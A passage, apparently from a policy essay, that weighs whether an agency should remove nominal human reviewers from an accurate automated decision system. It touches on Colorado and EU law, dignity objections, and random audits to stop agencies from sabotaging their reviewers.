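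If the algorithm alone is accurate enough, the agency could remove the nominal reviewer and accept that the system will be regulated as automatic. In the earlier calculation, an officer who reviewed a very accurate algorithm added more errors than she removed. In the twelve and a half days she needs to review 1,000 recommendations, she could decide 500 disputed claims from scratch, at 12 minutes each. Applicants would also know that a machine had made the decision. Colorado already lets an employer hire the top name on a ranked list without looking further, as long as the employer complies with the rest of the law and does not discriminate. In the EU, a welfare agency would normally need a law that authorises the automated decision and provides safeguards.

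People who never dispute a decision lose most from this arrangement because no human looks at their cases, though a reviewer who approved every decision gave them little attention before. Someone who believes that, as a matter of dignity, a person should make every refusal will object even if the number of errors falls. That objection is a reason to pay for officers who have time to consider each refusal, but not to keep an officer who lacks that time.

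If poor test results let the agency dismiss its officers, it also has a reason to train them badly and give them a useless screen. A regulator could remove that reason by allowing automatic operation only with regular audits of randomly selected decisions, and by requiring the agency to assign the officers to appeals instead of saving their salaries.
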